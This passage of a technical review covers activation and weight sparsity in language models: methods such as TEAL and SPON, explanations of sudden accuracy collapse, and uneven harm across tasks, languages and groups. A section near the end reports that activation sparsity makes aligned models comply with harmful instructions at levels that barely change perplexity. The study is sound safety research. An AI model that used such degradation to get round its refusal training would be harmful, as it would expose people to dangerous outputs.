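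Part of this acceleration comes from measuring in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and so exaggerates large increases. But in both Llama and Mistral, the loss itself also rose about eight times as fast in the last step as before it. Llama's loss rose more than twice as much as Mistral's at each stage.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect for TEAL on Llama-3-8B, with perplexity rising by 14% at 50% sparsity, compared with 24% in Xu and colleagues' test. One reason is that Xu and colleagues removed activations from every token, while Liu and colleagues spared the first ones. Later tokens attend unusually strongly to the start of a text, so errors there do more harm. The dense models' perplexities also differ, at 5.87 and 6.75, so the tests must have differed in other ways too.

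How sudden the fall looks also depends on which setting one adjusts. Szatkowski and colleagues found that with top-k, lowering k makes no difference over most of its range until the model reaches its critical sparsity, whereas lowering p reduces performance more smoothly. Since both rules give nearly the same curve of accuracy against sparsity, an engineer who adjusts k in large steps could see a sudden collapse even though accuracy falls smoothly as sparsity increases.

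### Replacing some of what was lost with a constant

Xu and colleagues developed a method called SPON, short for "spontaneous neurons", to reduce the damage. An ordinary sparse layer computes W S(X), where S sets the small entries of the input X to zero. SPON adds a constant:

Y = W S(X) + Wα

Training adjusts only the α vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so that the sparse model's predicted probabilities match the dense model's as closely as possible. Because α is the same for every token, Wα is fixed after training and can be stored as a bias, so SPON runs about as fast as TEAL.

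Replacing removed values with a constant instead of zero helps when their average isn't zero. Suppose an entry is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three tokens, always below the threshold. Setting it to zero gives a total squared error of 0.29, while replacing it with 0.3 reduces the error to 0.02. If the values were instead −0.3, 0 and 0.3, no constant would do better than zero.

For the model's final matrix, Xu and colleagues show that the best α approximately satisfies

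E[WᵀH(Wα − e)] = 0

where e = WX − W S(X) is the output that went missing, E is an average over text, and H measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each output score. Wα therefore approximates the average missing output, giving the most weight to errors that would change the model's predictions.

SPON repaired roughly a third of the damage to Llama3-8B:

| Model and sparsity | Dense | TEAL | SPON | Share of the rise removed |
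|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, 50% | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 | 32% |
| Llama3-8B, 60% | 6.75 | 11.62 | 9.63 | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, 50% | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 27% |
| Mistral-7B, 60% | 5.49 | 6.90 | 6.51 | 28% |

At 25% sparsity, where there was little loss to repair, both models did slightly worse with SPON than with TEAL. Some of the gain at higher sparsity came from learning the constants on WikiText, the collection of Wikipedia articles that the researchers also used for the test. When they learned the constants on general web text instead, at 50% sparsity SPON removed about 25% of the rise for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

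The effect on question answering was smaller. At 50% sparsity, Llama's MMLU score rose from 59.7% with TEAL to 61.0% with SPON, still well below the dense model's 68.1%.

In another version, the researchers trained the constants on ordinary next-token prediction, with no activations removed during training. This barely changed where Llama's MMLU score began to fall, moving the critical sparsity from about 22% to 24%. But the score fell less steeply, dropping 8.5 points instead of 11.1 between 50% and 60% sparsity.

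Xu and colleagues think SPON works because a sparse model has few neurons that stay active on every token, and the constants provide a stable reference. The experiments don't establish this. When the researchers learned a bias directly, a smaller Llama model's perplexity was 17.07, compared with 15.43 when they learned it through α. They say a bias is less expressive, but a freely chosen bias could equal any Wα, so the advantage must come from how training finds the constants.

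### Is it a mistake to remove the smallest activations?

TEAL and SPON both assume that small activations matter least. Song and colleagues argue that this assumption fails on modern models, especially when they write long answers. They instead rank neurons by how much each is estimated to contribute to the output.

If a neuron's activation is x and the gradient g shows how the log probability of the next token changes with x, the simplest estimate of its contribution is x × g. But removing neurons in one layer changes the activations in later layers, which makes these estimates unreliable. Song and colleagues derive an upper limit on this error and add half of it to each score:

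score = xᵢgᵢ + ½ |xᵢ| √(Σ gₖ²)

The sum is over all neurons in the layer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B did much better with this score than with magnitude. The results are in BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Neurons removed | Smallest activations | Lowest corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 26.5 |
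| 10% | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| 30% | 18.7 | 26.9 |
| 40% | 15.8 | 26.1 |
| 50% | 13.6 | 24.5 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 21.7 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 11.8 |

In the right-hand column, accuracy falls suddenly. The BLEU score stays close to the original until about 40% of the neurons are removed, then drops by almost ten points between 60% and 70%.

Song and colleagues summarise their results as up to 70% sparsity with less than 5% loss of accuracy. This is misleading because the 5% refers to BLEU points. At 60% sparsity, Llama's score falls from 26.5 to 21.7, a loss of less than 5 points but 18% of the original score. At 70%, Llama loses more than half its score. The 70% figure comes from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and MobiLlama-0.5B. Gemma-2B fell from 10.7 to 5.3, and MobiLlama-0.5B scored only 5.5 with no activations removed.

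BLEU is also a poor measure of answer quality. In one of the paper's examples, a question about eating watermelon seeds, removing 10% of the neurons cut the score from 6.7 to 1.7, although the answer was still fluent and true. In another, an answer containing nonsense at 50% sparsity scored 6.0, while a fluent one at 30% sparsity scored 4.6.

The square root in the correction is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the added term ranks neurons only by magnitude. In a layer with 10,240 neurons and gradients of similar size, this term would be about 50 times as large as x × g, and the corrected ranking would almost match ranking by magnitude. The large gap in the table therefore suggests that a few neurons have most of the gradient, or that the two methods differed in some other way.

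Scoring neurons for every token takes computation, so Song and colleagues propose training a small network to predict which ones to keep. Any prediction errors would add to the accuracy losses in the table.

### Tasks or methods?

Differences between tasks explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues mostly tested models on written answers, and Liu and colleagues' results show much more damage on GSM8K than on multiple-choice questions. Results with the corrected score also vary by task. On German-to-English translation with Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU fell from 48.7 to 40.6 with 10% of the neurons removed, to 13.8 with 30% removed and to 0.2 with half removed. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same model's accuracy fell from 77% to 35% at 50% sparsity, which is about the same as guessing among three options.

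But differences between tasks can't explain the conflicting results on PIQA, which all three groups used to test Llama-3-8B. Song and colleagues report a large loss of accuracy after removing the neurons with the smallest activations, fewer than 20% of the total. Liu and colleagues removed 25% of activations, and accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.5%. Xu and colleagues found no loss at 20%, even though they also removed activations from the first tokens.

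The groups removed different things. Liu and colleagues dropped individual entries from the input to each matrix. Song and colleagues switched off entire attention heads, as well as outputs of the activation function. In Llama, those outputs form the gate vector. Szatkowski and colleagues tested five options in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the gate vector tolerated the least sparsity.

Attention heads probably account for some, but not all, of the gap. In Phi-2, a smaller model, removing the weakest 20% of heads cut BLEU on TruthfulQA from 33.9 to 21.2, and removing the weakest 20% of feedforward neurons alone cut it to 24.3. Testing both scoring rules on the intermediate vector, while leaving attention dense, would show whether the corrected score chooses neurons better or mainly compensates for removing more sensitive parts of the model.

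## What makes the loss of accuracy sudden?

The loss of accuracy steepens partly because most methods remove the smallest values first, so each step of the same size in sparsity removes larger values than the last and does more damage. If a vector's entries follow a bell curve, the smallest quarter of them make up only 0.8% of the sum of squares, the next quarter 6% and the quarter after that 21%.

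Researchers have also blamed how tests score answers, errors that build up, a few parts a model can't do without, and phase transitions like those in physics. Each explanation fits only some collapses.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. The loss column below assumes the model gives each correct token probability p.

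| Success per token | Loss per token | 1-token answer | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 97% | 0.030 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |

Between the second row and the last, the loss rises by only 0.04, but accuracy on the long answer falls from 37% to under 1%. Accuracy usually falls less than this on real tests, because a correct answer can be worded in several ways and a model can sometimes correct a mistake.

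A model's scores can fall much more sharply than its loss rises. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) switched off 126 units in Qwen3-8B. Perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, but the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual problems and coding all fell to zero. Guessing would have scored 25% on the knowledge test, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

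A model can also collapse without losing much accuracy on a test. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set two weights in OLMo-7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73% to 61%. The test counts whichever of four fixed answers has the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, so the model never has to write anything.

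Scoring can't fully explain the sudden drop in accuracy, because in the Llama and Mistral models described in the previous section, the loss itself rose about eight times as fast between 50% and 60% sparsity as it had before.

### Errors that build up across layers

In the simplest model of compounding, each layer keeps a share η of the variation in its input, so a network with L layers keeps η^L. With 25 layers, that is 28% of the variation if η is 0.95, 7% if it is 0.9 and 0.4% if it is 0.8. A modest drop in η at every layer can therefore remove nearly all of the signal by the last layer.

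*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) attributes the loss of accuracy in pruned image classifiers to activations in the last layers becoming nearly identical for every image. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations using averages recorded during training. Pruning makes the activations vary less, but the recorded averages stay the same, so the network no longer scales them correctly. With 80% of its weights removed, ResNeXt-101 classified less than 4.1% of images correctly. Restoring the lost variation raised its accuracy to 78.9% without changing any trainable weight.

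This is strong evidence for compounding, because the remaining weights could still do the task. But most language models recalculate the scale for each token instead of using recorded averages, so they shouldn't fail in exactly this way.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* that an error in one layer of a language model raises the minimum error in the next. Their proof assumes that the next layer can't map a nonzero error to zero. A matrix with more inputs than outputs always maps some nonzero inputs to zero, so I don't think the proof holds in general. Their advice to remove fewer weights from early layers and more from late ones still worked well, lowering the perplexity of a 70% sparse Llama-2-7B by 52.

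Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, tested compounding more directly. They added random noise to the output of one layer of Llama-2-7B and measured the error, relative to the size of the activations, in every later layer. They summarise the result as a ratio:

r = relative error at the last layer / relative error where the noise entered

With noise at 1% of the activations' size, a level chosen to match the effect of pruning, r was usually above 1 for early layers and below 1 for middle and late ones. The later layers were correcting part of the error. With noise at 0.01%, the error grew whichever layer it entered.

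So errors don't simply multiply from layer to layer. The total error still tends to grow in a fully pruned model, because every layer adds its own. But this network corrected larger errors better than smaller ones, which should make accuracy fall more gradually. Compounding across layers would cause a sudden drop only if this correction failed at still larger errors.

Much of the accumulated error is also avoidable. Pruning methods usually adjust each layer separately to match the original layer's output. According to *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024), adjusting larger parts of a LLaMA-7B model together, with half its weights removed, cut the error at its last block by 87–94%.

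### Errors that build up across tokens

A model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes an answer, so one mistake can cause others. Suppose that everything after the first mistake is wrong. If the chance of a first mistake is 1% at each token, on average 63% of a 100-token answer is right, compared with 99% if mistakes didn't spread. If the chance is 5%, the average is 19%, compared with 95%.

Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalpel and Brush* that when a model always picks the most probable token, changing one choice changes all the text that follows. The new text isn't necessarily worse, though. Sparse models lose more accuracy on maths problems with written answers than on multiple-choice questions, which fits this explanation but fits all-or-nothing scoring equally well.

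To separate the two, researchers could have a sparse model continue partial solutions written by the dense model, and compare its error rate per token with its rate when it continues its own. If mistakes spread, it should make fewer errors when continuing the dense model's solutions, even at the same position in the answer.

### A few indispensable units

Some weights and units matter far more than others. *BERT Busters* (2021) gave an early example, showing that disabling 24 parameters raised the loss of RoBERTa, an older language model, almost fourfold, while disabling 24 randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect.

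Later studies found more extreme cases. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, although the exact datasets differ. The two studies of units also count many parts of a model outside the feedforward layers as "neurons".

| Model | Removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 weight | 8.1 | Infinite | Subramanian and colleagues |
| OLMo-7B | 2 weights | 9.6 | 42,024 | Subramanian and colleagues |
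| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 of 1.2 million units | 9.6 | 2,011 | Ji and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 of over 1.1 billion units | 10.2 | 22,400 | Qin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 units | 7.4 | 101 | Qin and colleagues |

Ji and colleagues chose as their "keystone" units those that were strongly active on four very different prompts. Switching off the same number of random units usually did little harm, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a maths test from 94% to 64%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the keystone units' activations with their averages was as damaging as setting them to zero. The model therefore depends on their exact values on each token, so constants like those in SPON, the repair method from the previous section, would not replace them.

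In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units that would harm each of 21 models if switched off. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and switched them off in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. They report that switching off one critical unit has little effect, but switching off the whole set causes a sudden collapse. They suggest that the remaining units can compensate until too few are left.

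The search stops once perplexity has risen at least tenfold, so it is hard to judge from the final numbers alone whether the rise was sudden. If perplexity rose gradually, the search would stop soon after that point. In Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity rose from 5.4 to 3.9 million with seven units turned off, which is far too large for a gradual rise. But in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it rose only about fourteenfold with 45 units off, which could well have been gradual.

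It is also unclear how many models depend on single weights. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models, using weights that earlier researchers had found by tracing unusually large activations. In five other models, they instead removed the two largest weights and saw almost no change. They conclude that the effect isn't universal, but they may have removed the wrong weights. The test does show that a weight can be among the largest in a model without being indispensable.

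Keystone units probably don't explain the usual fall in accuracy at around 50% activation sparsity, because they have large activations and methods that drop the smallest activations would normally keep them. Random removal is more likely to cause a collapse. If a model has three weights that are each indispensable, removing a random 10% of all weights has a 27% chance of hitting at least one. Individual models would then collapse at different sparsities, so the average accuracy over many models would fall smoothly.

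### When pruning empties a layer

Pruning can also remove every weight in one layer while many remain in other layers. If no connection bypasses that layer, no information gets from input to output, and retraining can't restore the network's accuracy. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) calls this layer collapse and identifies it as a cause of sudden drops in accuracy.

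Layer collapse can happen when a method ranks all the weights in a network together. Some gradient-based scores are highest on average in the smallest layer, so the method tends to empty larger layers first. Removing the same share of weights from every layer can instead leave too few in the small layers. At 99% sparsity, a layer with a million weights keeps 10,000, but a layer with 500 keeps only five. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned intrusion detectors, describes both problems and cites keeping a minimum number of weights in every layer as a simple remedy for the first.

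This type of failure does make accuracy drop suddenly, but it is less likely in transformers because the residual stream carries information past an empty layer. The model still loses whatever that layer would have added, which may be a lot.

### Is the collapse a phase transition?

A phase transition is a change in how a whole system behaves when some quantity, called the control parameter, passes a critical value. For example, iron loses its magnetism when heated above a critical temperature. This is a second-order transition, so the magnetism shrinks continuously to zero instead of jumping, but it shrinks fastest just before the critical point.

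Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, looked for such a transition in two small image classifiers. One was fully connected, and the other was convolutional. They trained them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on KMNIST, a harder collection of Japanese characters. They then removed the weakest connections in 5,000 steps, retraining after each one. The control parameter was p, the share of connections left. Near the critical share p_c, they fitted accuracy A to a power law:

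A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ

If the exponent μ were ½, accuracy would halve each time the distance from p_c shrank to a quarter. On MNIST, the fully connected network collapsed with less than 1% of its connections left. On KMNIST, it collapsed with about 1.2% left, and the decline was smoother.

The researchers suggest that this behaviour is universal, but the evidence is limited. For the fully connected network on KMNIST, the results were too noisy to give a reliable exponent. The formula also predicts zero accuracy at p_c, although guessing among ten classes gives about 10%. A true transition should get sharper as a system grows, and checking this requires testing the same design at many sizes.

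Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, found signs of a different type of transition on MNIST. They used dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and varied its rate separately during training and testing. They then measured how the test loss changed with the number of training examples, N:

loss ∝ N^α

More data lowers the loss if α is negative and raises it if α is positive. The loss rises because the network has learned something that it can't use with so many neurons missing. With 10% dropout in training, α changed sign when about 60% of neurons were switched off during testing.

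The difference between the two types concerns the correlation length, which is roughly the distance over which parts of a system influence one another. At a second-order transition, it grows as a power of 1/|p − p_c|. At a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, it grows faster than any power:

correlation length ∝ exp(a / |p − p_c|^σ)

σ is usually ½, but Pan and colleagues found values of 0.8 to 1.0, so they call the transition "BKT-like". A second-order formula fitted nearly as well. They used N in place of the system's size and varied it only from 10,000 to 60,000. The BKT formula depends on the logarithm of N, which changes by only about a fifth over that range, so it is hard to tell the two types of transition apart.

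A transition in this sense also doesn't have to involve a sudden drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues could locate the critical point from the loss, but not from accuracy, which fell too gradually.

I doubt we can learn much about large language models from either study. Both concern small networks that learn to recognise ten classes, while a language model has many abilities that can fail at different sparsities. Even if each ability had its own sharp threshold, average performance could decline smoothly. The two studies removed different things, so their different critical values and types of transition don't contradict each other.

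### Accuracy that falls, recovers and falls again

Some networks don't have a single threshold at all. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained image classifiers on data in which 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels were wrong. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights and retrained. As the networks became sparser, test accuracy went through four stages:

1. It stayed close to the original.
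2. It fell, although the network could still fit most of its training data.
3. It recovered, often to well above the original, as the network lost its ability to memorise wrong labels.
4. It collapsed, along with accuracy on the training data.

The pattern appeared with several datasets, network designs and retraining methods, and even when the researchers removed weights at random. With more wrong labels, accuracy first fell at lower sparsity and generally peaked at higher sparsity. The distance the weights moved during training followed a similar curve, which may help explain the pattern, but this is only a correlation.

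In such a network, performance can drop below 99% of the original as sparsity increases, then rise back above that level. In that case, the critical sparsity lies beyond the dip, and a less sparse model may perform worse. Someone who stops pruning at the first drop would miss the best network. However, the effect depends on retraining with noisy labels, so it gives little reason to expect a recovery after removing activations from a finished language model.

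### Retraining moves the threshold

Retraining lets the remaining weights partly compensate for the missing ones. It allowed Pesce and colleagues to remove up to 98% of the connections in their small classifiers with little loss of accuracy. Without retraining, performance fell quickly and the critical behaviour was no longer clear.

Language models can also lose far more than half their weights if the rest can adapt to the original training goal. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, argue that the "sparsity wall" at 50–60% comes mostly from methods that make each layer match its old output. Their method, ELSA, trains the whole model to predict the next token while pulling its weights x towards a sparse copy z. It repeats three steps:

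1. Adjust x to reduce f(x) + (λ/2)‖x − z + u‖², where f is the prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the pull.
2. Make a new z by keeping only the most important entries of x + u.
3. Add the remaining difference, x − z, to u, so that a persistent disagreement produces a stronger pull.

They compared it with SparseGPT, a standard method that works layer by layer, on the small language model OPT-125M.

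| Weights removed | SparseGPT perplexity | ELSA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49.8 | 43.0 |
| 80% | Over 1,000 | 47.5 |

The apparently sudden loss of accuracy between 60% and 80% sparsity therefore depends on the pruning method as much as on the model. ELSA doesn't prevent the loss entirely, though. With 90% of its weights removed, LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 27.8, much better than the scores in the hundreds from most other methods but still poor for a model of that size.

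### Can anyone predict the threshold?

Finding the threshold usually means testing a model at many sparsity levels. Koltcov and colleagues say their earlier work avoids this by calculating a "free energy", a quantity borrowed from physics, from the original network's activations. They report that free energy predicts accuracy after pruning and gives an estimate of the threshold.

In newer experiments, they had an AI agent choose which feedforward neurons to remove from a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, using at most 50 test runs. The agent removed 12.5–15% of the neurons while lowering BLEU by no more than 0.01 on average. Standard pruning, which took equal shares from every layer, exceeded this limit at every share they tested. The threshold therefore depends on where in the network the neurons are removed, so a prediction has to specify the pruning method too. The model also solved fewer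 equations correctly after the agent's largest removal, which the researchers consider consistent with a critical share but not proof of one.

Warning signs during pruning may be easier to find. In Pesce and colleagues' experiments, the remaining weights changed little between steps until the network neared collapse, and then changed much more. An engineer could use this increase to decide when to stop, but only after most of the pruning and retraining is done.

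### Steeper, or nearer the edge?

A steep fall in accuracy at high sparsity could mean that sparse networks are inherently more fragile, or just that they have fewer weights left. The smaller number of weights explains part of the steepness, because going from 80% to 90% sparsity removes half of the remaining weights, while going from 0% to 10% removes only a tenth.

The results for OPT-125M also suggest that distance from the threshold matters more than sparsity itself. At 60% sparsity, the two versions had fairly similar perplexities, but the same further increase in sparsity ruined one and barely affected the other. If sparsity alone caused the sharp loss of accuracy, both versions should have suffered it. The comparison is imperfect because ELSA could readjust the remaining weights at each sparsity level to suit the original training goal.

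Zhang's pruned vision transformers, described earlier, lost confidence faster than the original when random parts of an image were missing, which is some evidence of greater fragility in another sense. But they were already less accurate, so they may also have been closer to the point where accuracy falls sharply. A fairer test would start with a sparse and a dense network that have the same loss, remove the same share of each network's remaining weights without retraining, and compare how much the loss rises.

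## How should the risk of a sudden drop shape the deployment of sparse models?

People who deploy a sparse model often set its sparsity just below the point where its average score starts to fall. But critical sparsity differs between tasks, so a model that is just below its threshold on average may be well past it for some tasks, users or inputs. In Szatkowski and colleagues' tests of LLaDA-8B, four of the ten tasks had a critical sparsity below the 68% average, so at 68% the model would have lost more than 1% of its performance on each of them.

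### An example with two tasks

Suppose 90% of an assistant's requests are simple questions, with a critical sparsity of 55%, and the other 10% are maths problems, with a critical sparsity of 25%. On each task, the model loses 1% of its performance at the critical sparsity, and this loss doubles with every additional five percentage points of sparsity. The speeds are those TEAL, the thresholding method described earlier, reached with Llama-3-8B on an A6000.

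| Sparsity | Loss on questions | Loss on maths | Average loss over all requests | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.22× |
| 40% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.9% | 1.42× |
| 50% | 0.5% | 32% | 3.7% | 1.63× |

The average of the two critical sparsities is 40%. At that sparsity the average loss is under 1%, so the model seems fine, but it has lost 8% of its performance on maths. Choosing the sparsity to suit the maths problems avoids this loss but lowers the speedup from 1.42 to 1.22 times. A deployer who can tell the two kinds of request apart could use 50% sparsity for questions and 25% for maths. Neither task then loses more than 1%, and the overall speedup is about 1.58 times if the answers are equally long.

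### Forgotten examples and facts

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019), an early study of image classifiers, found that pruning affects some images much more than others and harms some classes far more than the rest. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites a follow-up in which compression consistently worsened the unequal treatment of underrepresented groups. More recently, Zhang removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights without retraining, and its accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%.

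*Compressing LLMs* (2023) introduced LLM-KICK, a set of tests for compressed language models. Most pruning methods caused significant losses, sometimes at only 25–30% sparsity, while perplexity barely changed. The models still wrote fluently but got facts wrong. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that models pruned in N:M patterns lost over 97% of their accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions. But models with half their weights removed could still answer well when the prompt included relevant documents.

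von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, seem to contradict this, because they conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge and damages reasoning much more. After they removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with Wanda, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. However, the knowledge tests were multiple-choice, which flatters a damaged model. On one of them, MMLU, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which leaves only about 43% of the model's accuracy above the level of guessing.

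In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format by asking the same questions with and without answer choices. With half of Qwen3-8B's weights removed, its accuracy at choosing among four answers fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. When it had to write the answer itself, its accuracy on a subset of the questions fell from 46.9% to 37.8%.

The pruned model retained much of its knowledge. When the researchers sampled ten answers per question, at least one was correct for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. This doesn't help a user who sees only one answer, but adding one worked example to the prompt cut the accuracy loss on Swahili questions from 23.5 points to 5.5.

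### Reasoning that doesn't stop

Pruning can make a model's accuracy collapse on difficult reasoning tasks while barely changing it on easier ones. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

| Test | Dense | 30% of weights removed | 50% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
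| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 42.2% | 41.1% | 6.7% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 71.9% | 68.9% | 61.7% |
| Temporal Sequences (working out when events happened) | 81.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% |

At 50% sparsity, a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.3% on AIME, but only from 99.9% to 97.6% on Temporal Sequences. Someone who tested only Temporal Sequences would conclude that 50% sparsity was safe. The same pattern appeared at other model sizes.

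Many of these failures may happen because the model never finishes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, gave pruned reasoning models maths problems that the dense versions had solved. When they raised the sparsity of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that ran out of tokens rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished attempts on a maths test already contained the right answer, typically 13% of the way through, but the model kept rechecking its work or repeating itself.

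Letting the model generate four times as much text hardly raised its accuracy. The researchers also gave pruned models the dense model's solutions and measured how likely the pruned models were to end the reasoning where the dense model had. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this probability was above 0.92 at 60% sparsity but about 0.04 at 70%. Up to 60%, then, the model would very probably stop when given a good stopping point, but its own reasoning often failed to reach one. Adding a fixed vector to its activations improved both stopping and accuracy without retraining. The researchers derived this vector by comparing completed attempts with ones that looped.

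Even when pruned models finish an answer, they can use more tokens than the unpruned model. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning raised one model's average reasoning length on school maths problems from 386 to 799 tokens and lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points. If pruning also made that model generate each token 1.5 times as fast, it would still take about 38% longer to answer.

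### Languages and accents

In Wen and colleagues' study, the same pruning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.1 points on English questions and 21.3 points on Swahili ones. *M-Wanda* (2025) found that the perplexity of pruned Llama models rose substantially between 45% and 50% sparsity, especially in underrepresented languages. English showed no such rise when the researchers used only English calibration text, the sample text used to determine which of the model's weights matter.

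The choice of calibration text affects which users are harmed, but a balanced mixture of languages doesn't always prevent uneven harm. In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), balancing the languages in the calibration text before removing two blocks from a Llama model improved its performance in Hindi and Marathi but made it much worse in Tamil.

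Some studies find little difference between languages in the damage from compression. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), which removed experts from mixture-of-experts models, compared English with other languages in 40 combinations of model and task. The damage was significantly worse outside English in nine of them, eight of which involved a single task, writing descriptions of internet domains. Part of the gap in that task arose because answers in other languages could fail by leaving the opening untranslated, which couldn't happen in English. Von Rad and colleagues found that compression hurt multilingual performance more than it hurt knowledge, but it didn't consistently affect rarer languages more than common ones.

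Results for speech recognition are also mixed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that average error rates hid widening gaps between groups of speakers in one dataset, but not consistently in another. Pruning did not narrow an existing gap in any dataset tested.

### Refusals can fail before accuracy does

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but activation sparsity can undo this training at levels that barely affect ordinary text. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied TEAL to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave the model 520 harmful instructions. A classifier labelled each response as harmful or harmless.

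| Activations removed | Perplexity | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| 25% | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| 50% | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| 90% | 206.47 | Almost none |

At 90%, the model is probably harmless only because it can no longer write anything meaningful. The 10% row matters most because perplexity hasn't changed to two decimal places, but the number of harmful responses has risen from 1 to 26. A margin that protects accuracy may therefore not protect refusals.

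The researchers then added similar random errors to ten models. All ten became more likely to comply with harmful requests before their ordinary text broke down. In Qwen2.5-32B, the share of harmful responses rose from zero to 37% while perplexity rose from 5.74 to 5.81. The errors seem to make the model's internal representations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average cosine similarity among harmful prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and their activations overlapped much more with those of harmless prompts.

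Weight pruning has given less alarming results for the same Llama model. When von Rad and colleagues removed half its weights, its safety score was 101% of the original. The safety score of Qwen-2.5-7B fell to 77–78%, although Qwen kept more of its reasoning ability than Llama did. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, they found essentially no correlation between a model's performance and its safety.

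This score isn't directly comparable with the share of harmful responses. It combines how well a model refuses misuse, resists jailbreaks and avoids refusing harmless requests, so a model that refuses less often can lose points on the first two and regain them on the third. The two studies also differ in what they removed. It would be useful to test models with each kind of sparsity on the same 520 instructions.

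Developers can also account for safety when they prune. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) proposes pruning as a way to make models safer. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a penalty for bias to SparseGPT, and in toxicity and safety tests it did no worse than ordinary SparseGPT. Both models in that comparison were pruned, so it doesn't show that either is as safe as the unpruned original.

### Bias and truthfulness

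To test for bias, Rath and Maliakkal pruned three models with Wanda and recorded how often each chose the stereotypical answer to 12,148 questions. The questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right response is always "unknown". The third option is a non-stereotypical answer.

| Model | Dense | 50% of weights removed | 70% of weights removed | Rise in perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
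| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% |

Perplexity was a poor guide to changes in bias. Mistral became far more biased while its perplexity hardly changed, and Gemma's bias stayed the same although its perplexity rose by almost half.

The results at 70% are harder to interpret, because a model that picks at random chooses the stereotype a third of the time. Rath and Maliakkal report that 47–59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at that level. They count a question as biased if any of five attempts gives the stereotype, and five independent random guesses would include it at least once 87% of the time. Much of this change could therefore come from random guessing. Mistral's 51.9% is well above chance, so it is better evidence of stereotyping.

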